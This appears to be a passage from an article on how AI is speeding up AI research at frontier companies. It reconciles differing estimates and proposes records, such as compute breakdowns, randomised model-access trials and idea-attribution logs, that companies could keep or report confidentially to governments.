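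The September and November findings can both be right, since September's covers only progress due to AI, while November's covers all progress on one kind of task. METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with the idea that doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift. Uplift seems unlikely to have risen tenfold between spring and autumn. Anthropic's earlier estimate may have been too cautious, or benchmark scores may have risen faster than other abilities.

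AI may also have helped in ways that a staff survey would largely miss, because staff don't notice them in their own work. For example, if models wrote better practice tasks for the next model, that model's scores on gradable tasks would rise without anyone at the company feeling more productive.

### Records that would separate the routes

Companies could publish much better evidence. Sarma and colleagues found that no systematic reporting exists on how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The September announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI are a useful start, but the figures are hard to compare because each company chose its own measures.

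Some of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would help separate speed from quality. A breakdown of compute by use would show whether a company is running more experiments or more AI workers. Records of researchers' time would show whether they use the hours they save on coding to choose and interpret experiments. A record of when companies use AI in high-stakes decisions would show whether AI is taking over judgement as well as labour.

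The breakdown has to be detailed because totals can hide large changes. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total hardly changed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on spending on experiments and on AI workers, the training compute of models released since 2024, and the number of researchers and engineers on staff, counted separately. They also suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. Current surveys mostly compare working with AI to working without it, but the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a new model adds beyond the last one. A company could randomly give some teams the new model a few weeks before the others and compare their progress.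 If it also gave every team the same number of experiments, a difference in what they learned would suggest that the new model helped them choose experiments or interpret results better.

To measure AI's contribution, a company would need records of who proposed each improvement. These records could also separate the five routes if they included how much each improvement helped and whether it changed the data, the training algorithm, the infrastructure code or the cost of inference. A model's idea for a faster kernel would then count separately from its idea for a better training method.

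Companies have strong reasons to keep such records secret. McCandlish says Anthropic removed from METR's report the details of what was driving Anthropic's acceleration, because they were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some metrics to governments in confidence, and that perhaps only industry-wide totals would be published. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check the underlying records.
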